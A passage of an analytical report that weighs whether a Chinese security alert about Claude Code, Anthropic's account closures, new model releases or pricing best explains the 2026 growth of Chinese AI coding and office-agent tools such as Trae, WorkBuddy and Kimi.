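| ZCode | None for the version launched on 1 July | Only a week of use before the alert to compare with |
| WorkBuddy, for comparison | 20.97 million desktop visits, June | More than 10 million daily users, November |

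IDC published its 2025 ranking in July 2026. If it keeps to the same schedule, its 2026 figures will appear in mid-2027 and will combine six months before the alert with six months after it.

Even if ByteDance published monthly registrations, they would be a poor way to detect the alert's effect. Before July, Trae was gaining about 330,000 accounts a month, or 11,000 a day, if the June total counted registrations. If 100,000 programmers had left Claude Code because of the alert and all had opened Trae accounts, they would have equaled about nine days of normal growth. The reseller network that Anthropic described in February had 20,000 accounts, fewer than Trae would have gained in two days at that rate.

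Monthly active user counts would be more informative, particularly for China alone. ByteDance's last count was 1.6 million worldwide at the end of 2025. If 100,000 regular users had switched to ByteDance, that total would have risen by 6 percent.

### WorkBuddy's growth

People leaving Claude Code could account for only a small part of WorkBuddy's growth. In June, Analysys counted an average of about 700,000 desktop visits a day in China. By November, Tencent counted more than 10 million users a day, a total that includes users abroad and is not limited to desktop programs. But the June figure counts visits, and one person can make several, so the number of daily users had probably grown at least fourteenfold.

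WorkBuddy's daily users would equal a third of the world's roughly 30 million programmers, and only some programmers in China had ever used Claude Code. Nearly all of WorkBuddy's growth must therefore have come from people who had never used Claude Code.

On the results call, Tencent's president, Liu Chiping, said that WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue. 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026) reports that annualised revenue, based on the most recent seven days, exceeded $500 million. At the exchange rate in IDC's figures, that is about 3.6 billion yuan, or three times what IDC expected Chinese customers to spend on AI coding tools in all of 2026.

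Part of the fivefold increase comes from timing. Tencent introduced WorkBuddy's enterprise edition in June, so the second quarter included at most one month of its sales. Even if monthly sales had stayed level, enterprise revenue would have been at least three times as high in the third quarter.

Liu attributed the growth to Tencent's pricing. WorkBuddy has a free tier that attracts users, and those who need more buy extra tokens. Some users were spending 40,000 yuan a month. He said that 60 percent of China's 100 largest companies had become customers since June, and that a considerable share of use came from abroad. He does not mention the alert or Claude Code in 东方财富网's account. A company president has an interest in crediting his own pricing, but a Chinese security alert would not explain much of the growth in other countries.

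Tencent was also spending heavily. Its adjusted operating profit for the quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, and would have been 83.3 billion without the new AI products. The difference of about 15 billion was up from roughly 10 billion in the second quarter, and covers the development of Tencent's Hunyuan models and several other products as well as free tokens for WorkBuddy. At November's pace, WorkBuddy earned about 0.9 billion yuan a quarter, which paid for only a small part of the group's costs.

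Tencent reported more than 100 trillion tokens in total, which works out to about 10 million a day for the average WorkBuddy user. That is as much as ten of the bug fixes in the earlier example, and surprisingly high for office work. A small number of heavy users, some of them probably programmers, may account for much of it. WorkBuddy has the same agent core as CodeBuddy and can write and run programs, so some coding may have moved to it from CodeBuddy. In that case, figures for CodeBuddy alone would understate how much programming people did with Tencent's tools.

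Tencent's growth also helped other Chinese companies. Liu said WorkBuddy had become the biggest buyer of almost every open-source model in China. Moonshot and Zhipu could therefore sell many more tokens without gaining users for their own coding tools.

### Kimi and other destinations

Programmers who left Claude Code could also choose Moonshot, which sold its own command-line tool, a coding subscription and API access to its models. 数智前线 reported, citing third-party industry information, that Moonshot's daily API sales rose at least sixfold after it released Kimi K3 in mid-July.

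K3's release explains the increase better than the alert does, although the increase came soon after the alert. If the alert had caused it, demand should have risen from 8 July, about a week before K3 was available. The sixfold figure is relative to demand before the release, which would already have included that rise. A general retreat from Claude should have helped Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance at the same time. The alert may still have added customers for K3, since programmers who had just lost Claude were looking for a replacement when Moonshot offered a good one.

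The sixfold figure measures sales, not the number of programmers using Kimi, and Moonshot changed its prices in July. API sales also include office work and orders from other companies, some of them foreign. In March, for example, developers found that the American company Cursor had trained its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in January, mostly from coding, so foreign and domestic demand for its models was already strong.

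Moonshot could not serve all the customers who came in July and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers. Its sales therefore understate how many people wanted K3. Some of the customers it turned away presumably went to other suppliers, which may explain part of those suppliers' growth that month.

On Juejin and CSDN, two Chinese websites for developers, users discussing AI office tools mentioned WorkBuddy and Trae more often than Alibaba's products, according to 钛媒体, which published no counts. Mentions include complaints and questions as well as recommendations, so they are at best a rough sign of which tools people had noticed.

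### Claude Code in China after the alert

Chinese developers were still routinely getting around Anthropic's restrictions when Chang wrote about the alert on 11 July. The NVDB had let them upgrade Claude Code instead of uninstalling it. Alibaba's ban applied only to its own staff at work, so an engineer could still have paid for a personal account and used it at home.

Anthropic's own actions were a bigger obstacle for many users. 李 reports that the company closed large numbers of Chinese users' accounts without notice from late June to early July, including both individual subscriptions and team accounts.

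If Claude use in China fell in July, Anthropic's account closures are a more likely cause than the NVDB alert. The closures began first, and programmers who lost their accounts had to find a reseller, open a new account or switch tools, while those who only faced the alert could ignore it and keep using Claude Code. A company with a team account could lose access for several programmers at once.

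The closures did not necessarily help Chinese tools. For example, the Beijing co-founder who lost Claude Code moved to Codex, which Alibaba's programmers had also used before the ban. Claude use could therefore fall by much more than use of the four Chinese coding tools rises.

The fall cannot be estimated from Anthropic's revenue, which had reached an annualised $47 billion in May, according to 数智前线. If Alibaba had spent the hypothetical $156 million a year entirely on Claude and then stopped, Anthropic would have lost about 0.3 percent of its annualised revenue. Growth elsewhere would have hidden the loss within days.

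A survey of Chinese programmers would be better evidence, but employees of companies with a ban have a reason to say they stopped, and people who buy from resellers may not know which model they are using, since some sellers misstate it. Anthropic can study payments, connections and behaviour, but it closes the accounts it recognises as Chinese, so any that remain are ones it has failed to identify.

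### Telling the causes apart

Within about three weeks, Anthropic closed accounts, Zhipu launched ZCode with free tokens, Alibaba banned Claude, the NVDB issued its alert and Moonshot released Kimi K3. Each possible cause of growth in Chinese tools would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern it would produce |
|---|---|
| The alert | A jump from 8 July, in China only, at most domestic suppliers, and strongest in state-owned and regulated organisations |
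| Growth already under way | The same pace before and after July |
| Anthropic's restrictions | Jumps after account closures and rule changes, with some users going to Codex, and similar moves at Chinese companies' offices abroad |
| Better Chinese models | A jump at one supplier after each release, both in China and abroad |
| Prices | More use after a free offer or price cut; more revenue without more users after a free offer ends |
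| Office agents | Fast growth among people who do not program, and slower growth in coding tools |

Growth before the warning was already fast enough to explain a large increase afterwards. Alibaba Cloud's revenue from selling tokens grew 15-fold in the first five months of 2026, according to 钛媒体, or about 70 percent a month if the rate was steady. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expected annualised revenue from AI models and applications to pass 10 billion yuan in the second quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. Management set the year-end target without knowing about the warning, so meeting it would not show that the warning had increased revenue. The targets also cover far more than coding, and Qoder's entire revenue in 2025 was less than 2 percent of the second-quarter target.

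The clearest changes were new models and lower prices. Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November in both CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy. Many WorkBuddy users reached their usage limits on the first day, and Tencent increased capacity tenfold. On 16 November it released Hy4 flash, a smaller model that costs one-twentieth as much per task by Tencent's own measurements. Hy4 flash processed more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). It also topped the daily ranking on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers worldwide access to many companies' models.

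Both releases came four months after the alert, and demand rose within a day. Kimi K3 produced a similar jump in July. Part of the increase was probably curiosity, since many people try a new model once, and a first-day record does not show how many kept using it. Still, a release or a price cut can raise demand enough to show in a company's published figures.

Hy4 flash performed slightly better than the much larger preview version of Hy4 and cost one-thirteenth as much per task. Its first-day use therefore does not show whether the better model or the lower price attracted users. Revenue figures would help, but sales alone can hide a rise in use. If the price falls to a twentieth and use rises twentyfold, the supplier earns the same as before.

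The move to paid plans before the alert could raise revenue without adding users. If Alibaba or ByteDance reports higher revenue from coding tools for the second half of 2026, some of the increase will come from people who already used the tools before July and now have to pay.

The rise of office agents best fits Tencent's figures, because Tencent reported enormous growth for WorkBuddy and published no figures for CodeBuddy. The lack of figures doesn't mean that CodeBuddy was shrinking, and in the summer a Tencent employee said that coding products still earned more than WorkBuddy. But companies tend to publish their most impressive numbers, and by November Tencent's came from office work.

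Anthropic's restrictions explain the company decisions better than the alert does. Tencent removed Claude Code two months after Anthropic extended its rules to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Alibaba acted little more than a week after the distillation accusation became public, during the account closures. The security argument in Alibaba's notice was based on the hidden marker, which developers had discovered without help from Beijing.

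The best way to measure the alert's effect would be to compare the growth of Trae's Chinese and international editions. Suppose that before July, both editions' active users grew by 5 percent a month, and that afterward the international edition grew by 9 percent a month and the Chinese one by 12. Improvements in Trae and a general rise in demand could explain the four-point increase that both editions shared, but the Chinese edition's extra three points would need an explanation specific to China. The alert could have contributed at most those three points, which would also include the effect of Anthropic's account closures.

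ByteDance could make this comparison from its own records. Weekly figures would be even better, because the closures began about two weeks before the alert and Kimi K3 came out about a week after it.

The alert probably had its greatest effect on organisations that had not yet decided which AI tools to allow. A security officer at a state-owned company could use it to reject a request for Claude Code, even though the text only advised users to uninstall or upgrade. This would not appear in the statistics as a switch, because the company's programmers would never have had Claude Code. The company might buy a Chinese tool months later, after a tender, and be counted as an ordinary new customer. Some of the large companies that adopted WorkBuddy may fit this description, but Tencent began selling them the enterprise edition in June, before the alert.
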